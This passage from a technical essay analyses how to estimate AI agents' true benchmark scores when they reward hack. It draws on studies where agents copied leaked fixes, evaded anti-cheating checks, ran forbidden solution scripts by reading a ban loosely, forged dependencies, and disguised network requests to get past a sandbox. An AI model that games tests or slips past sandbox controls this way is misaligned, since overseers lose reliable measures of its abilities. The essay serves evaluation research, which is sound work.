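But Gui found that agents searched for leaked answers mostly on the hardest problems, and several of the tasks METR lost were long ones. The unflagged runs are therefore easier on average than the full set. In the made-up example, the agent passes 12 of the 16 unflagged runs, or 75%. But ten of those 16 runs are on one-hour tasks, compared with ten of the original 20. Calculated separately, the pass rate is 90% on the one-hour tasks and 50% on the others. Weighting the two equally, as in the original set, gives 70%.

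This correction works if the flagged tasks are no harder for the agent than unflagged tasks of the same length. The data are then "missing at random", which means that whether a run is missing depends only on things the evaluator has recorded, here task length. METR's logistic curve makes a similar correction automatically, because it predicts success separately for each length. Dropping runs therefore distorts a time horizon less than it distorts a plain pass rate, as long as some unflagged runs remain at every length.

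Tasks of the same length can still differ greatly in difficulty. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose time horizon is about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on around a third, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. Suppose an agent like this takes shortcuts only on the tasks it always fails. Someone judging by the other tasks of the same length would conclude that it could have passed most of the flagged ones, when it would have passed none. Such data are missing not at random, meaning that whether a result is missing depends on the result itself, even among tasks of the same length. The traces can't rule this out because they don't contain the missing results.

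METR's human data has a similar problem. METR calculates most task lengths from successful attempts only, but people who fail a task might well have needed longer than those who finished it. ErnestScribbler (2026) estimates in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that accounting for failed attempts raises the time horizons by 28% to 47%, but their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

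### Worst-case bounds

Even when r is unknown, it must lie between 0 and 1. The counterfactual score must therefore lie between C/N, which counts flagged passes as failures, and (C + F)/N, which counts them as successes. Such limits are often called Manski bounds after the economist Charles Manski, who argued that researchers should report what the data imply without assumptions about the missing values before adding assumptions to narrow the range.

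For the 100-task agent with 40 clean and 40 flagged passes, the bounds are 40 and 80. The true score would be 65 if the agent could have solved 25 of the flagged tasks without the shortcut, and 50 if it could have solved only 10. Both scores fall within the bounds. The distance between the bounds is always F/N, the share of runs that are flagged passes, so more runs of the same kind will not shrink it. METR's interval of 5 to 40 hours covers a different uncertainty, which comes from having a limited number of tasks and runs. It is calculated on the assumption that every cheating run should count as a failure.

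The bounds hold only if the audit catches every pass earned by a shortcut. A missed one counts as a clean pass and can push the lower bound above the true score, while a legitimate pass flagged by mistake only widens the range. The bounds also assume that all other results would have been the same if the shortcut had been unavailable. If an agent failed a task because it wasted time looking for a leaked answer, the true score could exceed the upper bound. A cautious evaluator would count such failures as possible passes too.

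When an agent takes shortcuts on tasks of many lengths, counting every flagged run as a success may not give the highest possible time horizon, because extra passes on short tasks can lower it. In the made-up example, the flagged runs are all on 16-hour tasks, and the bounds are 7.4 and 91 hours. If the agent passed 70% of the 16-hour tasks and its pass rate on one-hour tasks rose from 90% to 95%, the horizon would fall from 91 hours to 49. The better result on short tasks makes the curve steeper, so it reaches 50% at a shorter task length.

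Bounds this wide often don't help in choosing between agents, but a fairly modest assumption can narrow them. If agents take shortcuts mostly when they are stuck, then without the shortcut they should do no better on flagged tasks than on unflagged tasks of the same length. The result with flagged runs dropped then becomes the upper bound, which narrows the range in the example from 7.4–91 hours to 7.4–16 hours. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the range would be about 11.3–71 hours, before allowing for the very large sampling error in the upper figure. The assumption fails for an agent that looks up answers out of habit or because copying is quicker, since it may take most of its shortcuts on tasks it could easily have solved.

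### Filling in the missing results

Imputation replaces each missing result with a prediction from similar cases. The simplest version uses the agent's pass rate on unflagged tasks of the same length. In the example, this would credit the agent with two of the four flagged passes, giving a horizon of 16 hours. Dropping the runs gives the same answer because the curve already compares tasks by length. To improve on this, an evaluator needs a better measure of difficulty than human time.

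Nguyen and Fithian's model of task difficulty could help replace the results of cheating runs, although they developed it to improve time horizons. They reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models with item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together. Their model estimates each task's difficulty partly from its length and partly from how the AI models performed on it. It also allows for tasks in the same family being unusually easy or hard. Difficulty rises fairly steadily with the time humans need, but it barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes, so within that range human time is a poor guide to which tasks an agent would have passed.

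With such a model, an evaluator could estimate the agent's ability from its clean runs and predict its chance of passing each flagged task. If three flagged tasks had predicted chances of 60%, 30% and 10%, together they would add one expected pass. Counting them as failures would add none, and counting them as successes would add three. To show the uncertainty, the evaluator should randomly draw a pass or failure for each task from those chances, recalculate the score, and repeat this many times. Treating the predictions as observed results would make the final interval too narrow.

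The prediction still assumes that, among tasks of equal estimated difficulty, the agent would have been as likely to pass without a shortcut on the tasks where it took one as on the tasks where it didn't. The recorded runs can't test this assumption, and it fails if the agent cheats after getting stuck on tasks that other models find easy. The method is also least reliable when an agent cheats on nearly all the hardest tasks, which is when the evaluator needs it most. There are then few clean runs of similar difficulty, so the predictions depend mainly on the shape of the fitted curve.

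### Should shortcut runs count as failures?

METR's standard rule has several advantages. It gives an agent no credit for cheating, as in most human examinations. Developers then have a reason to train models that don't cheat, whereas counting cheating runs as successes would reward cheating. The rule is also simple to apply, and two evaluators with the same flags will get the same score. If detection is complete and the exposures did not affect the other runs, the resulting pass rate is also a lower bound on the counterfactual pass rate.

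The objection is that the score measures conduct and capability together. Suppose the made-up agent would have passed two of its four flagged runs without a shortcut. A second agent, equally capable but never taking shortcuts, passes five of its ten runs on 16-hour tasks, so its time horizon is 16 hours. The first agent's published horizon is 7.4 hours. A developer could more than double that published horizon by training the first agent to stop cheating, without making it any better at software.

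METR believes that the prompts in its harness and the exact wording of the task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Adding a warning to the prompt could therefore change a model's score under the failure rule without changing the model's abilities.

How much this matters depends on what the score is for. A company choosing a coding agent may want cheating to lower the score, because cheating would also be a problem at work. A safety evaluator often needs to know whether a model is capable enough to be dangerous, so a score that is too low is the more serious error. METR was considering whether GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research. The 11.3-hour figure is a lower bound, so it could not have ruled this out, even with perfect detection of cheating.

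## Removing one exposure at a time

Rescoring requires the evaluator to assume a value for r, the share of flagged passes that the agent would have earned anyway. An evaluator who can still run the agent can instead estimate r with an ablation, which means removing one exposure, keeping everything else the same and measuring how the score changes.

### How to run an ablation

The evaluator first has to name the exposure precisely, for example as "the later commits in the git history" rather than "leaked answers", which could also cover the web and files left in the container. The evaluator then builds a second version of each task that differs only in that exposure, here by deleting the later commits and leaving the files, tests and network connection unchanged. The same model attempts both versions with the same prompt, harness and budget, preferably several times per task. Finally, the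 evaluator subtracts one pass rate from the other for each task and averages the differences.

It is hard to remove one exposure without changing anything else. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) studied machine-learning tasks in which the agent could edit the program that scored its work. Scoring with a protected copy stopped such edits from affecting the score, but made the median run about 25–31% longer. If the extra time counted towards a time limit, the agent would have less time for the task, and part of any fall in its score would come from the delay.

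An ablation also needs enough runs to separate a real effect from chance. With one run of each version on 500 tasks and a pass rate near 50%, the difference in pass rates has a standard error of up to 3.2 percentage points, so a gap of 5 points could easily be noise. CAISI found that agents had looked up newer code in 0.1% of its SWE-bench Verified logs. No affordable ablation would detect an effect that small.

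### The effect of access and the effect of use

An ablation measures the effect of having access to the exposure, averaged over all runs, including those in which the agent never touched it. The made-up agent from earlier passed 80 of 100 tasks, 40 of them with a shortcut. Suppose it passes 65 when the evaluator removes the exposure. Access was then worth 15 points. If the exposure made no difference to the 60 runs without a shortcut, the other 40 runs gained all 15 passes between them:

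effect of use = effect of access / share of runs using the shortcut = 0.15 / 0.40 = 0.375

Each flagged pass therefore added 0.375 of a pass on average, and r is 0.625. We couldn't have gotten r from an audit of the traces. Because r is an average, we can't tell from it which of the 40 tasks the agent would have solved without the shortcut.

The calculation fails if the exposure also affects runs that don't benefit from it. If the agent also failed five other tasks because it searched fruitlessly for leaked answers, access raised its score by only 10 points. Dividing that by 0.40 gives 0.25 and an r of 0.75, although the agent would still have earned only 62.5% of its flagged passes without access. The estimated effect of access is correct with or without these extra failures, but the estimated effect of use is correct only without them.

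The effect of access also depends on how easily the agent can find the exposure. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) put the answer to the word game Wordle in a file and varied how well they hid it. Two models, Qwen3.6-plus and Kimi K2.5, took the shortcut in every run when the prompt told them where the file was. They never took it when they had to look for the file, even when listing the current directory would have been enough. Removing the unannounced file would show no effect for these models, although it contained the complete answer. The same file could have a large effect with a different prompt or a model that searches more.

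An evaluator can estimate the effect of using a shortcut more closely by focusing on runs in which the agent used it. *Glasseek* (2026) does this for agents that answer questions by searching the web. It reports accuracy on the questions from those runs before and after the harness blocks access to benchmark material, and several models' accuracy drops noticeably. However, an agent might not use the same material on a second attempt even with nothing blocked, so a fairer comparison would rerun the selected questions both with and without the block.

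### Five published gaps

Shao and colleagues report a Mislead gap, the score with the shortcut minus the score without it, for five cases. All five gaps are large, but they come from quite different comparisons.

| Case | With shortcut | Comparison | Gap | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildClawBench, empty chapter summary | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | Same submission, rescored after a validity check |
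| EdgeBench, autolifter | 0.980 | 0.121 | 0.859 | A different submission |
| EdgeBench, cylinder wake | 1.000 | 0.165 | 0.835 | A different submission |
| Causal discovery | 0.639 | 0.018 | 0.621 | Either the order of the data or the agent's code |
| Frontier Science | 0.850 | 0.403 | 0.447 | Probably different runs |

ByteDance's Seed team built EdgeBench and described the two cases in *EdgeBench* (2026). In the cylinder wake task, agents predict how a fluid flows past a cylinder. The agent that reconstructed the hidden answers from over 400 rounds of feedback submitted them as a lookup table and scored 1.000, while the best submission based on a physics model scored 0.165. In autolifter, a program-synthesis task, an agent noticed that the anti-cheating checks skipped one folder and moved a forbidden solution there. It scored 0.980, while the best submission that followed the intended route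 scored 0.121.

The team did not report a rerun with the loophole closed in either case. An agent with a working shortcut has little reason to keep improving an honest solution, so a rerun might have scored well above 0.165 or 0.121. The team calls these cases development diagnostics, not official model results, and it revised or excluded the affected tasks.

### The causal-discovery case

The agent in this task had to work out causes and effects from a table that always listed causes first. The direction is normally the hard part, because a correlation between A and B may fit "A causes B" as well as "B causes A". The agent's code allowed each variable to be caused only by variables in earlier columns. This settled every direction in advance and left the much easier problem of finding which earlier variables matter, which ordinary regression can solve. The score rose from 0.018 to 0.639.

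An evaluator can remove this exposure with almost no side effects by shuffling the columns and relabelling the correct answer to match. This leaves the measurements and the intended problem unchanged. Shao and colleagues recommend this repair, and they say in their main text that they compared the case with shuffled or otherwise non-leaking data. But in their appendix they describe the change from 0.018 to 0.639 as a jump in a single turn, which sounds like a comparison between two successive versions of the code on the same ordered data.

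What the gap measures depends on which account is right. If 0.018 was the agent's previous attempt, the gap measures the effect of one change to the code, and a few more turns of honest work might have raised the score considerably. If 0.018 is the finished code's score on shuffled data, the gap shows that the code relied on the order. But 0.018 would still be a poor estimate of what the agent would have scored without the shortcut, because code that assumes a false order can do worse than code that assumes none. Estimating that score requires a fresh run of the agent on shuffled data, where it could notice that the trick fails and try something else.

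### The Frontier Science gap

The Frontier Science gap is the difference between traces that closely match the source paper and the rest. The appendices by Shao and colleagues describe no separate runs without the papers, so the gap is probably a comparison of runs grouped by what the agents did.

Difficulty can badly confound such a comparison. Suppose half the questions are easy, with an honest score of 0.8, and half are hard, with an honest score of 0.4. Finding the paper adds 0.1 to the score on either kind. If agents find it for 80% of the easy questions and 20% of the hard ones, the runs with the paper average 0.82 and the others average 0.48, a gap of 0.34, which is more than three times the real effect. If agents instead look for the paper mostly when they are stuck, the comparison will understate the effect or even reverse its sign.

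A correct answer will often resemble the paper even if the agent derived it independently, so sorting by resemblance would tend to put the better answers in the matching group even if no agent had copied anything. Comparing runs on the same question would control for question difficulty but not for this bias. Blocking the papers and rerunning every question would address both.

None of the five gaps can serve as a correction for a whole benchmark, and Shao and colleagues don't average them. They could calculate a gap only where a comparison score happened to exist. Faulty scoring and feedback account for three of the five cases but only six of the 352 misleading traces in their audit. Multiplying 0.447 by the 67% of audited Frontier Science traces that they flagged wouldn't give a reliable correction either. The result, 0.30, would contain all the confounding in the 0.447, and they audited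 only traces that passed.

### When one shortcut can replace another

Many benchmarks have more than one exposure, and an agent that loses one may simply use the next. In the 100-task example, suppose that each published fix is both in the repository history and on the web:

| | Fixes on the web | Web copies blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Later commits present | 80 | 80 |
| Later commits deleted | 80 | 65 |

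Deleting only the commits doesn't change the score, because the agent finds the fixes online, and blocking only the web copies doesn't change it either, because the agent finds them in the history. An evaluator who ran only these two ablations would conclude that neither exposure matters, although together they raise the score by 15 points. The traces could also be misleading. If the agent always checks the history first, every flagged pass will show it using the commits, yet deleting them won't lower the score.

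Atinafu and Cohen ran an experiment of this form. Their agents could inflate a result by editing the scoring program or by reading the test data during training. The experimenters ran them with neither route closed, one closed, and both closed. A scripted attacker compromised every run in which at least one route was open and none in which both were closed. The paper describes the two routes as independent failure modes, which is right in the sense that closing one doesn't close the other. But their effects on the overall rate aren't independent, because closing one route lowers the rate only if the other is already closed.

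Ordinary agents in the same experiment, by contrast, tampered with the scoring program in half of the runs where it was editable and never tried to read the test data, so protecting the scoring program was enough to stop them. The experiment used TinyLlama, a very small model, and a somewhat larger Qwen model. A more capable agent might well have tried to read the test data once the scoring program was protected. Atinafu and Cohen also mainly measured how often the agent compromised a run, so these rates don't give the size of the inflation gap.

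An experiment that tests every combination of conditions is called a factorial design. It lets the evaluator calculate the interaction, which here is 80 − 80 − 80 + 65 = −15. If the interaction were zero, the two separate effects would add up to their joint effect. A negative interaction means that the exposures can replace each other.

The interaction is positive when two exposures work only together. In the hardest version of their Wordle test, Roth and colleagues encrypted the answer and put the key in a separate directory. Removing either file would disable the shortcut, so each single ablation would show the full effect, and adding the two results would count that effect twice.

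In a full factorial design, each added exposure doubles the number of benchmark versions, so two exposures require four versions and five require 32. Evaluators can test a selected fraction of the combinations if they assume that most interactions are negligible, but that assumption is often wrong when answers have leaked.

Someone may also want to know how much of the total gap to attribute to each exposure. Shapley values, which come from game theory, provide one way to divide it. The evaluator considers every order in which they could remove the exposures, notes how far the score falls at each step, and averages the falls for each exposure. With two exposures, A and B, the share of A is:

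½ [v(A and B) − v(B)] + ½ [v(A) − v(neither)]

where v is the score with the named exposures present. For the commits, this is ½ (80 − 80) + ½ (80 − 65) = 7.5 points. The web copies get the same share, and the two add up to the full 15. However, a maintainer who deletes only the commits will see no change, not a fall of 7.5. Shapley shares divide up a known total and don't predict the effect of any particular repair. A corrected score doesn't need them at all, because it depends only on the 65 in the last cell, where every exposure is closed.

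### Shortcuts planted by the experimenter

An ablation can remove only exposures the evaluator knows about. Experimenters can avoid this problem by planting a shortcut themselves. They could then include it in a randomly chosen half of the runs, and the difference in scores between the two halves would estimate the effect of access without the confounding in the Frontier Science comparison. The main planted-shortcut studies instead leave the shortcut in place for every run and measure how often agents take it.

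*BAITBENCH* hides its shortcuts in the data. In one of its three tasks, an agent predicts a number for each record, and the records come from groups, such as users or devices. Each group has its own offset, which the agent can't work out from the other columns. But the groups in the public test also appear in the training data, so the agent can look up the offset. A held-out test contains only new groups. Seven agents made 180 runs each across the three tasks, and AI judges classified 57.1% of their decisions on those runs as reward hacking. The rate was 82.5% on the task with group offsets and 16.3% on a task whose labels were coin flips.

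The benchmark then compares each submission's public and held-out scores. On the two tasks with numerical predictions, the median error was 1.005 higher on the held-out test for submissions judged to be reward hacking, and 0.012 higher for the others. This is good evidence that the public gains weren't genuine, but it overstates the inflation gap.

The designers' settings show why. The other columns account for 40% of the variance in the target, the offset for 40% and noise for 20%. A good honest model can't predict the offset or the noise, so its typical error is √0.6, or about 0.77 standard deviations, on either test. A lookup that averages a group's four training values has an error of about 0.5 on the public test. It has no values for the new groups in the held-out test, and if it predicts the overall average for them, its error is 1.0. The lookup's error therefore differs by 0.5 between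 the two tests, although on the public test it improved on the honest model by only 0.27. The difference is larger because the held-out score comes from a submission built around the shortcut, not from the one the agent would have produced without it.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) planted shortcuts in 89 ordinary command-line tasks by adding a folder called `admin` that contained the reference solution and the tests. The environment recorded every access to those files, so detection is exact for the planted files and doesn't require an AI judge. But the recorded rates are lower bounds on all reward hacking, because an agent that used some other shortcut would count as clean. Running the same agents on the original tasks would supply the missing comparison needed to calculate an inflation gap.

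Without that comparison, an estimate based only on the runs in which the agent left the shortcut alone may be too high. Roth and colleagues report a "hack-free win rate" for their text games, which counts only games without a hack. In games with a hidden solution file, this rate is 74% for OpenAI's o3 and 73% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but o3 took a shortcut in 29.1% of its runs and Sonnet in 1.8%. In a separate experiment, most models hacked more as the games got harder, so the 74% may leave out many of the games that o3 would have lost.

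Planting a shortcut also measures only the effect of that shortcut. A folder of solutions in the working directory is easier to notice than a commit deep in the history, and an agent may wonder whether it was put there as a test. The result may therefore not apply to the exposures a benchmark already had.

### Telling the agent not to use the shortcut

If the evaluator can't remove an exposure, they might ask the agent to leave it alone. Roth and colleagues tested four instructions on their command-line tasks, from a vague warning about a vulnerability to a ban on reading the folder. The table gives the share of runs in which each agent accessed the planted files:

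| Model | No instruction | Vague warning | Warned of a leak | Told to avoid solutions and tests | Told not to read `admin` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

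The explicit ban completely stopped three of the five models from accessing the files. The vague warning is the more realistic condition, since an evaluator who knew where the leak was could usually delete it. The warning roughly halved the rate of access for four models, but Gemini accessed the files more often after the warning than before. In one run under the explicit ban, GLM-5.2 had already executed the solution script, and it reasoned that the instruction prohibited reading the files, not running them.

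In the runs without an instruction, some agents that opened the folder may not have known they shouldn't. Roth and colleagues say the folder's README file indicates that agents should not explore it, but the text they reproduce only explains what the files are for. In one run, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the task without it.

*BAITBENCH* gives a less encouraging result. The validity rule described earlier also mentioned duplicates and overlapping groups in the prompt, which comes close to naming the planted shortcuts, but the rate of reward hacking fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4's rate fell by 24.4 points, which accounted for much of the change. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose by 8.3 points, possibly by chance.

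The study also matched 552 pairs of runs on the same model and data, one with the rule and one without it. The agent hacked both times in 282 pairs and neither time in 188. It hacked only without the rule in 55 pairs and only with it in 27. The 27 pairs suggest how much agents vary from run to run, so in some of the 55, the run with the rule would probably have been clean even without it. In the pairs where the agent hacked both times, the rule raised the share of runs in which it openly questioned the validity of its method from 9.7% to 26.5%, but it still submitted the hacked solution.

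An instruction can also lower a score for reasons unrelated to the shortcut. In a preliminary experiment for BAITBENCH, Claude Opus 4.6 had to train a small model to solve school mathematics problems, without the usual rules against cheating. It cheated in two of three runs, and average accuracy was 79.1%. When one added line asked it to log its experiments, it cheated in none of three runs, and average accuracy was 70.7%. An ablation would count the whole 8.4-point drop as the inflation gap, but most of it probably came from something other than the absence of cheating, such as the time spent on logging or luck in so few runs. The three scores without that line were so close together that even the run without cheating must have beaten the best logged run, which reached 72.0%.

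## Rerunning the benchmark in a sealed environment

Deleting one exposure can leave a score unchanged because the agent finds the same answer elsewhere. To correct the score for a whole benchmark, an evaluator can close every known exposure at once and rerun the agent in this sealed environment. The new score estimates the counterfactual score, and the standard score minus the new one estimates the inflation gap. The evaluator doesn't have to decide which runs used a shortcut. But the estimate is right only if the agent can't access any answers in the sealed environment and still has everything it was supposed to have.

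### How to seal a coding benchmark

Most leaked fixes come from the repository history or the public web. Jain describes how Cursor blocked both sources for SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 bug fixes in several programming languages. Before the agent starts, Cursor's strict harness deletes the `.git` directory and creates a new repository with a single commit containing the files as they were before the fix. The harness restores the original history only for scoring, so that the tests run as usual. It also blocks network access, except through a proxy that lets the agent install software from approved package registries. Jain calls this proxy a best-effort control.

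Other evaluators vary in how tightly they seal their benchmarks. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) replaces the history in the same way but blocks only five GitHub domains, so the agent can still reach a copy of the fix on any other site. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes a set-up that has no network access and removes only the history after the date of the bug report. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) let the agent's container connect only to the model. They then apply the agent's changes to a fresh copy of the environment and run the tests there.

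### Standard and strict scores

On SWE-bench Pro, Opus 4.8 Max's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% in Cursor's strict harness. One might have expected a larger drop, because an audit had found that the model retrieved the fix in 63% of its passes. Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. Opus 4.8 Max's lead over Composer therefore widened from 12.4 points to 19.0.

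Jain gives a fuller table for SWE-bench Multilingual. The words in brackets are reasoning-effort settings, and the last column compares each model's rank in the two harnesses.

| Model | Standard | Strict | Gap | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 | 1 → 1 |
| Opus 4.8 (xhigh) | 88.9% | 80.7% | 8.2 | 2 → 2 |
| Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 | 3 → 3 |
| Opus 4.7 (xhigh) | 83.7% | 78.6% | 5.1 | 4 → 5 |
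| Opus 4.8 (high) | 83.1% | 79.3% | 3.8 | 5 → 4 |
| Opus 4.8 (medium) | 81.9% | 77.8% | 4.0 | 6 → 6 |
| Opus 4.7 (high) | 81.4% | 77.8% | 3.7 | 7 → 7 |
| Opus 4.8 (low) | 79.5% | 74.4% | 5.2 | 8 → 14 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 | 9 → 18 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 | 10 → 11 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 | 11 → 13 |
| Opus 4.7 (medium) | 77.3% | 75.7% | 1.6 | 12 → 9 |
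| GPT-5.5 (high) | 77.3% | 74.7% | 2.6 | 13 → 12 |
| GPT-5.4 (high) | 76.8% | 73.3% | 3.5 | 14 → 16 |
| Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 | 15 → 8 |
| Opus 4.6 (high) | 76.1% | 75.2% | 0.9 | 16 → 10 |
| Opus 4.7 (low) | 75.9% | 72.6% | 3.3 | 17 → 17 |
| GPT-5.5 (medium) | 75.3% | 74.2% | 1.1 | 18 → 15 |

In the strict ranking, Composer drops from 9th to last, and Opus 4.6 (max) rises from 15th to 8th. The exact order in the middle means little, since only 2.8 points separate 8th place from 16th.

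A model also seems to gain less from thinking longer in the strict harness. Going from medium to max effort raises Opus 4.8's score by 9.3 points in the standard harness but by only 4.2 in the strict one. More than half of the gain in the standard harness may have come from finding more published fixes.

Cursor sells Composer 2.5, so it had an interest in the outcome. The result was bad for Composer, which had the largest gap on SWE-bench Pro, but Jain also uses the problem to argue for benchmarks built from private code, such as Cursor's own CursorBench. Cursor's environment images predate the SWE-bench maintainers' removal of later commits, so evaluators with newer images might find smaller gaps. The gaps also depend on the prompt, since models tried to hack more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping.

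An evaluator can't take Cursor's gap for a model and subtract it from a score obtained with another harness. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), which used a different harness, deleted only the later commits from the 300 Multilingual tasks and compared eight models before and after. None scored higher afterwards, and Opus 4.7 fell by 8.0 points. In Cursor's study, Opus 4.7 lost between 1.6 and 5.1 points, depending on effort, even though Cursor also closed the web. Each Claw-SWE-Bench figure comes from a single run, so some of this difference may be chance.

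Some agents rarely use an open network to cheat. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) left the web open, and manual checks found no run in which an agent looked up the fix. But in Liu and Han's early runs with web access for *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), 71% of attempts by DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the fix from GitHub, so they discarded those runs and switched to offline runs. *GameLogicBench* (2026) compared open and sealed runs on tasks drawn from game repositories. Four of its five configurations retrieved the original source code, and all four scored higher with the network open.

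For the strongest current agents, the gap between open and sealed scores must be tiny on some benchmarks. Dan and colleagues repaired or discarded 480 of the 731 SWE-bench Pro tasks, and Claude Opus 5 passes 99.4% of the remaining 642 in their sealed environment. Web access could therefore add at most 0.6 percentage points. With the network open, Opus 5 still downloaded the task's own repository in 25 of 642 runs.

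### Closing a route and closing a channel

An evaluator can test a seal by replaying the commands from a recorded shortcut and confirming that they fail. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) show why this isn't enough in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*. They distinguish route closure, where the recorded exploit no longer retrieves the protected information, from the stronger empirical channel closure, where no new run reaches the information by any route. The stronger kind is "empirical" because it holds only for the agents, harnesses and number of attempts that the evaluator tried. Luo and colleagues, who work at Scale AI, the publisher of SWE-bench Pro, followed three tasks from the original shortcut through repair to new runs.

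In a SWE-bench Pro task on Ansible, an agent searched the commit history, found the commit with the fix and displayed it. The task's configuration also contained that commit's identifier in a field the harness never executed, so editing the field would have looked like a repair but changed nothing. Removing the commit from the container the agent used fixed the problem. The agent's old command then returned an error, and new runs passed the task without the shortcut.

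On another SWE-bench Pro task, an early repair blocked the recorded git command but left a readable copy of the hidden test elsewhere in the container. The replay failed, as it should, but one of seven new attempts read the copy. After the researchers deleted it, two models made more attempts. One attempt passed honestly, and none accessed the test. These attempts are too few to establish that no route to the test remains. If each attempt has a one-in-seven chance of finding an open route, four attempts will all miss it 54% of the time, and eight will all miss it 29% of the time.

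The remaining task comes from the benchmark Agents' Last Exam. The agent receives 3D models of an industrial robot's parts and must write a file describing how the parts and joints fit together. Three models had each found a published description of the robot in a different repository, so blocking those addresses would have left others open. The researchers instead cut off external network access and gave each model three new attempts. Only Fable 5 passed, and only once, after working out the position of every joint from the shapes of the parts. One pass in three attempts shows that the task is solvable, but it is compatible with a true pass rate from about 6% to 79%.

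*Code Isn't Memory* (2026) points out that deleting the references to a git commit doesn't delete its contents. An agent that knows the commit's identifier can still display the commit until git purges the data, and some SWE-bench Pro task names contain that identifier. An audit found five runs in which, even after a full purge, the agent had displayed older commits that changed the same files as the fix. Those commits predate the bug report, so removing them would have changed the task.

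Cursor's exception for package registries may also leak answers. A later release of an open-source library normally contains the fix, and CAISI caught o3 reading or installing newer versions of the code it was meant to repair. Unless the proxy also restricts versions, an agent could do the same in the strict harness. In an earlier version of *DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark of software documentation, 6% of runs copied from other agents' runs stored on the same machine, which neither a clean history nor a blocked network would have prevented. Sealing the environment also can't remove answers the model memorised in training.

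### Removing legitimate help

A seal that also removes documentation, packages or tools makes the inflation gap look larger than it is. In the robot task, Fable 5 couldn't install a common library for handling 3D shapes because the network was off, so it wrote its own file reader. Some of the eight failed attempts may be due to the missing library rather than the missing answer.

Coding benchmarks have similar problems. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) blocks web retrieval but acknowledges that some bug reports link to pages or images that help explain the bug. Cursor's single commit also hides the history from before the bug, which a programmer might read to learn why someone wrote a line of code. Epoch AI keeps that history, along with any hints it contains. Blocking the network can also break tools. OpenCode, a coding harness, downloads a search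 program the first time the agent needs it, so Liu and Han had to install it in advance. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) disables internet access for SWE-bench Pro but leaves it on for Terminal-Bench 2, whose tasks require it.

The effects are hardest to separate when an evaluator removes the answers and the tools together. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a suite of 47 contract-analysis cases in which agents could browse their workspace. The agents found cached results from earlier evaluations and copied the expected answers. Their score of 100% revealed the copying, because one case had a faulty expected answer that no honest analysis would produce. Wahi then deleted the cached results and removed all the agents' tools. The score fell to 68.1%, which Wahi calls the agents' true capability.

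That figure is for agents that can't open any files, including reference files their instructions told them to read. In one of Wahi's tool-free tests, agents timed out on four cases because the prompt required them to read such a file, and all four passed after Wahi rewrote the prompt. Four failures of this kind in the contract suite would account for 8.5 of the 31.9 points lost. Deleting the cached results but keeping the tools would have given a much better estimate of the inflation gap.

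Faulty tests can make a score from a sealed run understate an agent's skill, even if the agent has everything it needs. Dan and colleagues counted 141 SWE-bench Pro tasks whose tests check for something the instructions never mention. In one task, the program had to report an app called `Sample`, but the instructions led agents to report `Sample.app`. An agent can pass such a test by copying the maintainers' fix but fail it with a reasonable fix of its own. The team compared results before and after repairing the instructions for 27 of the tasks. Every earlier configuration had failed 18 of them, and all the frontier systems now solve 15. The 73.0% for Opus 4.8 Max may therefore be a fair estimate of its score on the original benchmark without leaks, but still understate its ability to fix bugs.

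An evaluator can measure how much help a seal removes by running the open and sealed set-ups on tasks with no published answer, such as bugs from private repositories. If sealing lowers the score on those tasks too, leaked answers can't be the reason.

### Changes in the agent's behaviour

Agents may keep looking for an answer that the sealed environment doesn't contain, as they did in Gui's tests, and each failed search leaves less time for the task. Dan and colleagues allow 50 minutes per task, and Gemini 3.8 Flash reached that limit in 78 runs. It passed 65 of those runs with the work it had finished, but an agent that had spent the first 20 minutes searching would often have finished less.

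Whether time lost to blocked requests makes the sealed score wrong depends on what the score is meant to estimate. An agent that searches for published fixes will probably also search when it works on a bug nobody has fixed, so the lower score is a reasonable prediction for that work. But it underestimates what the agent could do if it worked on the bug from the start. Checking the traces for time spent on blocked requests, or repeating some runs with a larger budget, would show how much the lost time matters.

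A sealed environment can also lead agents to new shortcuts. Some agents in Dan and colleagues' tests couldn't download a software dependency, so they forged one by editing the shared package files or inventing a version of the package. These runs passed when the verifier ran in the agent's own container but failed in the fresh copy, which contained the agent's code changes but not the forged files. In another run, Gemini disguised a request for a package as traffic to the model, but the network block stopped it.

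### Comparing the two runs task by task

The standard and sealed runs cover the same tasks, so the evaluator can compare them in pairs. Suppose the agent attempts each of n tasks once in each environment. It passes b tasks only in the standard environment and c tasks only in the sealed one. Tasks with the same result in both cancel out, which gives:

gap = (b − c) / n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

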